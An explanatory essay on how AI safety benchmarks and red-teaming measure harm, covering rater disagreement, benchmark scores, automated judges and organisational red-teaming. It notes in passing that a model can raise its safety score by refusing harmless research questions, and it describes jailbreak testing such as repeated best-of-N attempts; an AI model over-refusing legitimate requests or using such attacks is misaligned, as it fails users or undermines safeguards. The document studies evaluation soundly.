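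That seems right, but a more precise scale could still have removed much of the numerical disagreement. It could have specified whether an explicit reminder was necessary, and the psychiatrists could have applied that rule even if one of them thought it was wrong. They would then have disagreed about the choice of rule instead of the ratings, and a reader who saw only a high kappa would miss that disagreement.

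Three raters are also too few to show how widely people hold each view. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, most of which the researchers had chosen because they were borderline. People disagreed more about prompts of middling to high harm than about plainly harmless ones. One contentious prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. Raters' backgrounds and values explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings on their own, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of these traits. Much of the variation came from differences between the prompts, which limited how much the raters' traits could explain. The study supports the view that some disagreement is systematic, but it doesn't show that most of it reflects people's values.

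Developers can try to find out why their annotators disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement. One calls for clearer instructions, another for a better policy, and the third for a design that accommodates several points of view. A majority vote among three people cannot show which source is responsible. As *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out, a two-to-one split may only mean that one person misread the post. Asking the same people to label the disputed items again a few weeks later would help, since a careless mistake is less likely to recur than a considered opinion.

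### Leaving out the disputed prompts

Some developers avoid the problem by discarding items on which rater agreement falls below a set minimum, much as DeepNetwork's data scientist deleted the borderline loan applicants. This can raise a model's published safety score. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 prompts, raters agree on 700 and disagree on 300. A model fails on 14 of the agreed prompts (2%) and, by majority vote, on 60 of the disputed ones (20%). Its score is 98% safe if the developer drops the disputed prompts and 92.6% if the developer keeps them.

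Dropping the prompts can also change which model ranks first. In the table below, model A is the model just described. Model B does slightly worse than model A on the clear prompts but much better on the disputed ones.

| Model | Failures on 700 clear prompts | Failures on 300 disputed prompts | Score without disputed prompts | Score with all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 (2%) | 60 (20%) | 98% | 92.6% |
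| B | 21 (3%) | 15 (5%) | 97% | 96.4% |

The developer may have a good reason for leaving the prompts out. If the raters were tired or the instructions were vague, the labels on those prompts are partly noise. The 92.6% score also depends on the majority vote, so it is not the only correct score. If the developer instead counted an answer as a failure whenever any rater objected, and failures on the disputed prompts rose to 40%, the overall score would fall to 86.6%. A model could also improve its score by refusing to discuss research on self-harm at all, which would not help a nurse or a student.

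It would be more informative to publish two scores, 98% on the 700 prompts where raters agreed and 80% on the 300 where they disagreed.

### What 210 benchmarks report

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, defining safety broadly to include fairness and privacy. They examined what each benchmark covered and how it turned a model's answers into a score.

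| Feature | Number of benchmarks (of 210) | Consequence for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only known risks, defined in advance | 170 (81%) | A good score says little about unexpected failures |
| Uses a pass rate as its main or only measure | 166 (79%) | Minor and severe failures may count the same |
| Uses a fixed set of data | 186 (89%) | The test may fall behind current use |
| Tests single exchanges only | 143 (68%) | Harm that builds up over a conversation goes unmeasured |
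| Names the risks it leaves out | 72 (34%) | For the rest, readers must work out the gaps themselves |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 (17%) | Only 14 of these give a principled reason for the levels |

These counts depend on the same kind of judgement that safety raters make. One researcher classified each benchmark, another checked the result, and they settled disagreements through discussion. Their description of the process gives no kappa, although they advise benchmark developers to report one. They ask readers to treat the counts as signs of a trend rather than exact measurements. They stopped collecting benchmarks once new ones revealed no new patterns, so the percentages describe their collection and not necessarily the whole field.

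In their review, Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the benchmarks acknowledged some kind of uncertainty, including unstable model behaviour and limited samples. Li and colleagues cite this figure more narrowly, as the share that disclosed uncertainty about labels, which makes disputes over labels look better documented than the review shows.

The review also demonstrates how little a refusal rate says about what users will encounter. Yu and colleagues took refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, and multiplied each failure rate by how often the subject came up in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. The model refused 95.1% of the benchmark's hateful or toxic prompts and 80.6% of its sexual ones, so it failed about four times as often on sexual content. But hateful requests made up 0.14% of the real ones and sexual requests 5.93%. The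 estimated rates of exposure are about 7 in 100,000 requests for hateful content and 1,150 in 100,000 for sexual content, a difference of more than 160 times. (The paper's main text attaches the larger figure to violence, but its appendix and the arithmetic show that it belongs to sexual content.)

The multiplication assumes that a model fails as often on everyday requests as on benchmark prompts, which testers may have written to be difficult. It also ignores severity, even though one answer that helps somebody plan an attack could matter more than a thousand crude stories. The researchers offer it as an illustration and acknowledge that WildChat may not represent all users. Still, it gives readers a better idea of what the score might mean in use than a single average over all subjects does.

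### How a benchmark goes out of date

Li and colleagues wanted to talk mainly about concept shift, in which people's idea of harm changes after a benchmark appears. Participants expected this but also described changes in what people ask about or post. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Another said that online communities kept finding new ways around filters, which left him "playing catch up".

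They were more worried about data leakage, which occurs when benchmark prompts end up in a model's training data. They raised it even though the interviewers had told them it was outside the study's scope, which suggests that they meet it often. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, one condition for generalising from a score is that the test data must be independent of the model. Leakage undermines this condition, and a model might then refuse a prompt it has seen in training but answer a reworded version. The evaluation specialist believed that a prompt was valid only until he shared it, and he estimated an expiry date for every dataset he published.

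Participants also complained of saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines it as the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably tell the leading models apart. On MNIST, for example, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy. In safety work, a saturated benchmark can still show that a later version has got worse, as with the teaching chatbot's criteria. High scores could even be good news if the prompts have not leaked and still resemble what people ask. One participant doubted that any measure stays useful for long once people aim for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

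Although participants were aware of these problems, only the evaluation specialist had updated their benchmarks since publication or planned to. The developer who had heard nothing from users had originally meant to continue but saw little reason to. The mental health developer needed new data, which was hard to obtain. Academics also have little career incentive to maintain benchmarks. A PhD student interviewed by Hardy and colleagues said that conferences were more likely than not to reject a paper that presented a new dataset without a new method.

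Companies have the user data that would show when a benchmark is outdated, but academics generally do not. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST could collect information on which benchmarks people use and share it with benchmark developers. They also want shared rules for revising and retiring benchmarks. When a benchmark's prompts are revised, new scores are not comparable with old ones. A developer could run both versions on the same few models to estimate how much of any change in scores came from the new prompts.

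### Why public benchmarks are still worth having

Even if companies decide by internal tests, and the people who build public benchmarks do not use them at work, outsiders may still need these benchmarks to check and compare results. Without the shared data on Highleyman's punch cards, other laboratories would have had to take the inventors' word for the 78.4% figure. An academic researcher told Hardy and colleagues that with benchmarks "the whole community knows you measure the same thing". Internal tests may resemble real use more closely, but if two companies each report 98% on their own prompts, the public cannot compare the results.

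Developers of shared tests acknowledge the drawbacks of these tests. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which presents an industry consortium's attempt at a common standard, argues that well-designed benchmarks can drive research but concedes that benchmarks can mislead and encourage narrow goals.

Governments need independent tests too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications critical of benchmarks for the European Commission's research service. They note that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The review warns against trusting benchmarks too much, but without independent tests, officials would have to rely on whatever companies chose to show from their own unpublished tests, which would be even harder to check.

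Li and colleagues propose keeping both kinds of test and asking companies to publish at least a general description of their internal methods. That would help outsiders judge the methods, though they still could not check the results. Publishing the prompts would let them do so but would also risk leakage. Netflix faced a similar problem and kept one test set private so that contestants could not tailor their systems to it. An independent body could do the same for safety by testing every company's model on hidden prompts and replacing them regularly. It could then publish each old set, including disputed items, so that outsiders could examine the labels behind earlier scores.

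## How red-teaming datasets define harm and success

Red-teamers must decide where to look for failures and what counts as one, unlike people who run a ready-made benchmark. They often publish their prompts as a dataset, and researchers who reuse it adopt many of those decisions. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused such datasets.

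They found 107 candidates through sites where researchers share data and code, ranked them by downloads, citations and similar signs of influence, and invited 76. Of the 22 who accepted, 12 had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones, though some of the creators had also used other people's data. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers read each participant's publications beforehand and asked about specific choices in them, to make it harder for people to describe an idealised procedure. Fifteen participants were doctoral students, and only three came from industry.

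### Search or classification

Twenty participants described red-teaming as a search. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so the difficulty lies in finding the ones that work. They judged a method by how often its attacks succeeded, how much of the range of possible prompts it covered and how varied its prompts were, since many prompts may differ by only a few words. The other two saw red-teaming as classification, the task of recognising offensive or self-contradictory content. They compared results with labels fixed in advance and used measures such as the F1 score.

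Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace the search view to people's training in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and the classification view to training in language processing. The participants' backgrounds fit this explanation only loosely. Fourteen of the 22 described themselves as specialists in language models or language processing, but only two took the classification view.

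When a search finds little, either the model is robust or the search was poor. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that automated attacks typically fall well short of complete success even against undefended models, and that human attackers still do better. A 3% success rate may therefore reflect the attacker's limits as much as the model's strength. Classification gives a more definite result, but only for kinds of content that someone labelled beforehand.

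Nineteen of the 22 participants worked on single-turn prompts, meaning one message and one reply. Several knew this was a limitation. One said a model might be hard to break in the first turn of a conversation but much easier to break later.

### Where the harm categories come from

People who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm. Some had little choice, because few datasets existed when they began. Others chose a dataset that earlier papers had used so they could compare their results fairly with previous work. Several relied on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, or on BeaverTails, which sorts harmful questions into 14 categories. One person found that many BeaverTails entries were rewordings of the same harmful action.

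Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers for *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Twenty-three adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the model that judged the answers, and 23 gave no definition. Some papers combined approaches. The review covers major-conference papers that call their work red-teaming, so it may miss industry reports and related research under other names.

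Some participants did question the datasets they inherited. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, another widely used dataset, because the labels did not match his understanding of copyright. Another took most of his prompts from the illegal activities in an existing dataset and gave less attention to fake news about celebrities, calling illegal suggestions the "most important and most straightforward" category. Importance and ease of testing are separate reasons to choose a category, and choosing one because it is easy to test may mean neglecting one that matters more.

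Reused prompts can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts that other researchers had written to violate AI companies' policies. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Answering the harmless ones would still have raised a model's attack success rate.

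Participants who built datasets from scratch had to decide for themselves which harms to include. One team working on stigmas asked people for examples and read the literature, then kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another participant fixed 22 categories before testing began, while a third collected real conversations and sorted them into six types of risk. Fixing categories in advance keeps a study focused but may exclude unexpected harms. Categories drawn from conversations can include those harms, but they depend more on the judgement of the person sorting them.

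### Language, law and culture

A participant working abroad could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he did his research. Two others were unsure whether a model that supplied Ed Sheeran's lyrics had infringed copyright. Another found a difference that testing in one language would have missed when he asked a model in English and in Chinese whether using a mobile phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. The English answer sarcastically warned that damage was inevitable, while the Chinese answer told him not to worry and to keep using the phone.

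Participants also doubted that they could settle such questions alone. One said that judging instructions for making poison gas required a professional, and that social scientists might notice things that computer scientists overlook. None of the 22 had worked with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming. A team without a chemist can judge only whether an answer looks like working instructions, though the interviews do not show how much the lack of outside expertise affected participants' results.

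Translating a dataset solves only part of the language problem. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French for *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. They found no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili. One Swahili dataset of 101,014 items consisted of posts from three collections already in the audit, so counting all four would have greatly overstated the available evidence. One person assessed each language's part of a dataset, so another auditor might grade some gaps differently. Still, a developer's claim to have tested a model "in 14 languages" could rest on thousands of prompts in French and a few hundred machine-translated ones in Hausa.

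### How a missing category disappears

Suppose a dataset has 500 prompts on five subjects, and a model gives harmful answers to ten. The developer reports a failure rate of 2%. If the dataset had also included 100 prompts about emotional dependence, and the model had failed on 40 of those, the rate would have been 50 out of 600, or 8.3%. The results table has no row for the missing subject, so nothing in it shows readers that the subject was left out. When the developer shortens the result to "2% of harmful requests", the claim seems to cover emotional dependence too.

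When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published no score for emotional reliance. The system card disclosed this gap in general terms, mentioning that work on better benchmarks for emotional distress was under way. In October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model and published *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for which it created new test sets on emotional reliance and mental health. The company also said that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

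Testers can also include a type of harm that their scoring tool has no category for, so the list of prompts alone does not show what a test measures. AdvBench contains requests for fake news, but OpenAI's Moderation tool, which some researchers use to judge answers, has no misinformation category. When Wan and colleagues ran the tool on answers to AdvBench prompts, it missed 35 answers that a human annotator had called harmful, 23 of which were responses to requests for misinformation.

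### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Interview participants often found it hard to say whether an attack had worked. A model might refuse at first and then give the harmful answer anyway, or respond badly once and well the next time. One participant said that successful attacks "aren't always as harmful as they seem", because a model asked how to build a bomb may invent instructions that pose no danger.

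Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the prompt asked from whether the output could cause harm. In their example, a model asked for fake news writes a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. The model has complied in a sense, but the output is unlikely to harm anyone. Their rule for success depends on the subject. An answer about weapons counts as a success if it gives steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work, while fake news has to be plausible enough to do damage.

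Most participants trusted people more than machines to make these decisions, and eight of them used some human evaluation. But one participant had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, too many for people to read. Researchers therefore use three main kinds of automated judge. The simplest looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any answer without one as a success. The second is a classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The third is a language model, which the InstructAI developers used.

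Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 answers from two versions of Meta's Llama model. The human annotator had counted 48 of them as harmful. The table shows the results for six of the judges, with both models combined.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | Harmless answers flagged (of 992) | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | – | – | 4.6% |
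| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 4.5% |

GPT-4o with the five-point scale produces exactly the same rate as the human annotator because its misses and false alarms happen to cancel out. The annotator considered a third of the answers it flags harmless. A developer who compared only the totals would think the judge was excellent, and might then use it on another model where the errors do not cancel.

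The choice of judge also affected which model looked safer. The human annotator found little difference, with attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation produced a wider gap, 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged Llama 3's refusals when they mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier reversed the order, at 4.4% and 1.9%, although that difference could be due to chance. The paper's first author did all the human labeling, so those labels are useful for comparison but not definitive.

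### What a judge's errors do to the rate

In an invented example, a red team collects 2,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, so the true success rate is 5%. The judge catches 80% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 80 harmful answers and 95 of the 1,900 harmless ones, 175 in all, and the team reports a success rate of 8.75%. More than half of the reported successes are false alarms, because harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones.

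Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

reported rate = share of harmful answers caught × true rate + share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true rate)

With the same judge, other true rates give these results:

| True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.75% |
| 5% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |

This judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. It would report 5% for a perfectly safe model. If a developer cut the true rate from 5% to 1%, a large improvement, the reported rate would fall only from 8.75% to 5.75%.

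If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the reported rate. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate from 8.75%, then dividing by the difference between the 80% of harmful answers the judge catches and the 5% false-alarm rate, gives the true rate of 5%. But the error rates have to be measured on answers like those in the test. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The judge still reports 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, because it makes more false alarms on the first and more misses on the second. Errors can also vary by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

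*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes, more alarmingly, that automated judges do only slightly better than chance on the output of adversarial attacks. The researchers compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. However, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. Wan and colleagues included such refusals, and all eight of their judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. The two results are compatible because judges handle obvious cases well but doubtful ones badly. When few attacks succeed, the measured attack success rate depends largely on the doubtful cases.

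Using several judges may not solve this. One interview participant scored answers with three judges, expecting them to make up for each other's inconsistencies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on verdicts that contradicted the human labels. Agreement is more reassuring if the judges tend to make different mistakes, which a team can check only by having people label a sample.

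### One attempt or many

The attack success rate is not always a share of attempts. Many researchers try each prompt several times and, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, count it as a success if any attempt works. The rate is then a share of prompts, and more attempts can only raise it. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99^(number of attempts)

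If a jailbreak has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 10% after ten attempts, 60% after 90 and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because Huang and colleagues had given their own method that many attempts at each prompt. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their method and 31% for a rival, but the rival had only one scored answer per prompt, so the comparison could not show which method was more effective.

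Models with the same single-attempt failure rate can also differ greatly after many attempts. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of 1,000 prompts when testers try each prompt once. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt, so after 90 attempts per prompt, testers would expect about 595 prompts to have caused at least one failure. The second always fails on the same ten prompts and never on the rest, so its total stays at ten. Testers have to repeat the prompts to tell these models apart.

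Repeating a request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten, if its errors are independent. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, unaltered, 100 times each. A judge that searched for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, but some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, which such a search cannot detect. A language model acting as judge counted 25. In their main test, both judges had given the same requests a success rate of 0% on this model.

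*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) argues that the attack success rate after many attempts reflects real risk better, because attackers can automate their attempts. That is right for a determined attacker who faces no limit, but a company may block accounts that send hundreds of suspicious requests, and most users never try to break a model. A developer could publish the rates for one, ten and 100 attempts, checked by the same judge, so that readers can choose the one that fits the user they are worried about.

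### The case for simple, repeatable measures

Despite these problems, the participants had practical reasons to keep using one crude number. They needed to compare their results with earlier papers, and large experiments cost money. They also wanted consistent judges. One complained that a language model acting as judge could score the same prompt differently each time, and said of such a method that "even if it is accurate, it cannot be trusted". Another participant's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models after the company flagged the red-teaming as a breach of its terms, and a study that depends on such access is hard to repeat.

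Schwinn and colleagues make the fullest argument for simplicity. For years, researchers who studied attacks on image classifiers announced defences that others later broke, often using existing standard attacks. Schwinn and colleagues blame poor evaluation and fear that research on language models will repeat the pattern, with the added difficulty that people disagree about what is harmful. They suggest testing narrow behaviours, such as whether a model obeys an instruction to use slurs. A program can detect a slur far more reliably than a judge can detect harm in general, so two laboratories should get the same result. Testing this way also reduces how much disturbing material researchers have to read.

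They acknowledge the main objection, which is that progress on a simplified problem can create a false sense of security because real attackers can use methods that the test leaves out. They therefore propose narrow tests as a complement to broader work. This seems sensible as long as the claim stays as narrow as the test. Anyone with the prompts and the model can check the modest claim that "the model produced no slurs in response to these 500 prompts". A broad rate from an unreliable judge sounds more useful to a customer but gives weaker grounds for trust.

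Some red-teaming doesn't need to measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as a kind of existence proof, and a developer can use a single harmful answer to improve the model, even if the prompt was unrepresentative. Unrepresentative prompts become a problem when somebody counts the harmful answers and presents the count as a level of risk.

### What the sample can show

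The interviews included 15 doctoral students, an undergraduate and a high-school student. The doctoral students are a good source on how academics make these datasets, and the ranking by downloads and citations favoured people whose work others use. But the pressure to publish new methods, which also discourages academics from maintaining benchmarks, may leave students little time to define harm carefully. One postdoctoral researcher had little enthusiasm for work that consisted of rewriting prompts, because he thought it contributed little technically. Companies have products to release and usually a written policy on what the model may say, so their red teams' definitions of harm may come from lawyers and policy staff instead of an older dataset.

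The lack of outside experts probably generalizes least. OpenAI says it worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its October 2025 update. Single-turn testing may also be less common where staff can study real conversations, though the interviews cannot show this.

At least one company, OpenAI, also uses automated judging. It scored the new tests in its addendum with language models, which checked whether each answer broke OpenAI's own policy. To estimate from these scores how often the tested model breaks the policy, a reader would need to know how many violations the graders miss and how many acceptable answers they flag.

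## How red-teaming works inside organisations

Academics who make red-teaming datasets choose their own targets and publish what they find, but a company's red team tests a product that colleagues built and managers want to release, and it usually reports to those same people. To find out how this affects the testing, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters* (2025). The interviewees red-teamed generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) or did closely related work.

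The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and asked early participants to suggest others. They revised their questions after two interviews, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. The participants included company staff, two people at firms hired to attack other companies' systems, an outside expert on a government project and five university researchers. Only two were women, and more than half had done the work for less than a year. The sample included a product manager but no senior executives, so its evidence about executives' motives is second-hand.

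### Testing a finished product

Red-teaming usually started after developers had built the software (11 participants) and sometimes only just before release (four). Fixing a serious problem is expensive by then, because it may mean redesigning the product. People in the organisation often oppose or delay the changes, which Ren and colleagues call "organisational resistance".

One participant from an outside testing firm had red-teamed weather-forecasting software. His team got it to produce invented disaster reports, which the leaders at first thought might attract traffic on social media. The team then found it could interrupt the system's core functions. The flaw was in the basic design, and the defenders (the "blue team") could not fix it. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, he said. "They want the blue team to win," he explained. If the software later went on sale,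 its developer could truthfully have said that specialists had red-teamed it.

On the fifth day of a test, another participant's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Red teams were also often small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

The interviews offer only indirect evidence about who can delay a release. No published account describes a red team with the power to block one, and in the weather case the leaders decided when testing ended. The nearest thing to a veto came from outside the organisation, in the standards for Apple's App Store. A participant who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up said that early results fell short of them. Her team tested how the app handled heavy traffic, weak networks and tricky questions,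 so the problem may have been reliability rather than harmful output.

### Familiar attacks and minimum standards

A red team may also miss faults because of habits in the organisation, which Ren and colleagues call "organisational inertia". One participant said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for the faults that the training suggests, where defences are already in place. Another said a manager had told his team not to use any strategy already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. If everyone follows that advice, nobody checks whether the fixes were made. A published attack that still works is arguably a worse finding than a new one, since anybody can look it up.

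Inertia can also arise when experts stand in for users. Psychologists advised on a therapy chatbot, but people were confused or annoyed when the chatbot gave them standard questionnaires, and the team had to shorten the questionnaires. When the interviewers asked whom red-teaming was meant to protect, participants gave vague and varied answers. One named only the customers of her company's shopping platform.

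The third term, "organisational mediocracy", describes organisations that deal with the worst harms only as far as regulators require. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and checked that a bot that comments on users' posts did not use them. The expert on the government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to get a chatbot to repeat them. A bot could pass such a test and still give dangerous advice that contained none of the listed words.

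An engineer at an e-commerce company said that violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single her company out. It would therefore avoid being the least compliant on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". This policy works only if regulators punish just the worst offender. If every company followed it, the standard could keep falling, and most of them could still say that no regulator had found fault with them. The therapy chatbot's developers were less calculating, and sent a human counsellor when test users showed signs of distress.

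Each of the three terms is based on a handful of accounts, and the keyword lists reflect Chinese regulation. But late testing also happens outside China.

### Why, when and by whom

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews, nearly all from 2023, and on observation of three public red-teaming events in the United States. The research institute Data & Society produced the study with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit that had helped host one of the events. Interviewees included company safety staff, contractors and community college students who had taken part in an event.

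Practitioners said they used red-teaming because generative models were hard to test in other ways. One industry safety specialist said it made up for the lack of good evaluations. Most practitioners thought the best time to red-team was before release but after other checks, since a red team should look for what routine checks have missed. Ren and colleagues instead recommend red-teaming throughout development. A late test can still be useful if the schedule leaves time to act on the results, which the weather project's schedule apparently did not.

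The safety specialist's team did a full red-teaming exercise only for major releases, because repeating it after every small change would be expensive and would slow down experiments. So when a company says it red-teamed a model, it may have tested an earlier version than the one people are using.

Practitioners wanted red teams to know how models work, how a particular profession works, and what different social groups find offensive, but they disagreed about how to balance these kinds of knowledge. A governance expert complained that companies relied on people with no training in testing, and asked why anyone should trust their results. A doctor who also worked in machine learning took the other side. She had read many papers about models that did well on medical exam questions, which she thought did not reflect the practice of medicine.

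### What "we red-teamed it" can mean

The practitioners agreed least on what red-teaming is, partly because people were doing it before it had that name. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who were attacking language models, mostly on their own initiative, and sharing the results online. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the launch of ChatGPT, when formal red teams for such models barely existed. The participants included professors, security testers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm, and many said they did it out of curiosity or for fun.

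Only four of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed called the activity red-teaming. Six called it "prompt engineering", and others compared it to alchemy or spellcasting. The researchers chose the term "red teaming" themselves after analysing the interviews. They defined the activity by five traits: it tests limits, has no malicious intent, is done by hand, builds on other people's results, and relies on an "alchemist mindset", meaning trial and error more than engineering. They had only the participants' word for the lack of malice, and they had looked for people who shared their methods openly, which would tend to exclude criminals.

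These volunteers could attack whatever they liked, and no manager could tell them to stop. But nobody asked them to cover a list of risks, and developers did not have to respond. Red-teaming inside companies has the same name, though most of these conditions are reversed.

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order, since rescinded, that required developers of certain powerful models to share their red-team results with the government. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 used the term "red teamers" "for simplicity" to refer to people doing several kinds of testing. Will Pearce, a cybersecurity practitioner, told Singh and colleagues that much of what people called red-teaming was "just scanning for normal things" that developers should have checked already.

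In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe how much the labour arrangements for red-teaming vary. The examples below come from their essay and the two interview studies of organised red-teaming.

| Testers | Example | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Outside specialists | More than 50 experts, before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 | Look for risks, mostly with a background in cybersecurity or in trust and safety |
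| Paid crowdworkers | Several hundred untrained people hired for Anthropic's research | Make a chatbot "behave badly" and judge its answers |
| Volunteers | Over 2,000 people at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 | Find failures in 21 set categories of harm |
| Researchers playing malicious planners | A RAND Corporation exercise in 2023 | Compare attack plans made with and without a language model |
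| A domain expert with a word list | The government chatbot in China | See whether the chatbot repeats sensitive terms |

All of these developers and researchers could say "we red-teamed it". The RAND exercise tested whether a model adds to the danger already posed by information on the internet, while the word-list test checked whether a chatbot would print certain words. To interpret the phrase, a reader needs to know at least what instructions the testers were given, what access they had to the system and how much time they had.

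### What happens to the findings

In the Chinese interviews, company red-teamers typically reported to the departments that ran or built the system. Many also suggested fixes, so it was often unclear where the red team's work ended and the blue team's began. Two university researchers said that testers in their position took findings directly to regulators, which companies generally avoided doing.

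Singh and colleagues found that organisations rarely told outside consultants what they had done about a problem. An academic who took part in one exercise heard that the developer might use the testers' prompts to update its safety filters. He also thought the content policy might change, but he never found out whether either happened.

Confidentiality agreements can keep findings from the company that paid for them. Some contractors avoided raising a safety issue with their client because they might later want to discuss it publicly, and feared that doing so would breach the agreement once they had raised it. Companies want these agreements so that they can safely show outsiders unfinished models, but as a result they may never hear about some of the faults.

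When a company does act, it seldom has a fix as definitive as a software patch. It can train the model further, change the filters or alter the surrounding software. Retraining a large model from scratch costs millions of dollars, and one auditor doubted that red-team findings would justify it. Fixes can also cause new faults. To counter bias, Google had Gemini add diversity terms to users' image requests, and in February 2024 people found that it was producing pictures of multiracial Nazi-era German soldiers.

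A single bad answer often isn't enough to prompt action. Paras (a pseudonym), who worked on responsible AI at a company, said that colleagues "push back" if someone proposes a policy based on one example. Staff then look for similar cases, agree on a label for the problem and measure how common it is. The people who choose which problems to measure first therefore also determine which ones are addressed later.

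### Why finding nothing proves little

A tester draws 300 conversations at random from everything that users ask a model, and finds no harmful answers. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

That is just under 5%, and it would be lower if the failure rate were higher. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This is only a modest assurance, because at a rate of 1%, a model that has ten million conversations a day would fail 100,000 times a day.

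A red team that makes 300 attempts and finds nothing can't infer from this how rarely the model fails in users' conversations. That inference requires a random, independent sample of those conversations, but red-teamers choose their prompts and use each answer to plan the next attempt. If 5% of users' conversations concern medicines, and the model gives dangerous advice in 30% of those, the problem occurs in 1.5% of all conversations. A random sample of 300 would miss it only about 1% of the time, but a red team that spent all 300 attempts on weapons and hacking would always miss it.

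A red team that did ask about medicines could find the problem, but someone would have to sample real conversations to learn how often it occurs.

Paras compared red-teaming to a rapid antigen test for COVID-19, in which a positive result is probably right but a negative one is weak evidence that there is no infection. The comparison is too favourable to red-teaming, because researchers have measured how many infections antigen tests miss but not how many faults red teams miss. A developer could roughly estimate this by planting known faults in a copy of the model and counting how many the red team finds, although real faults might be harder to spot.

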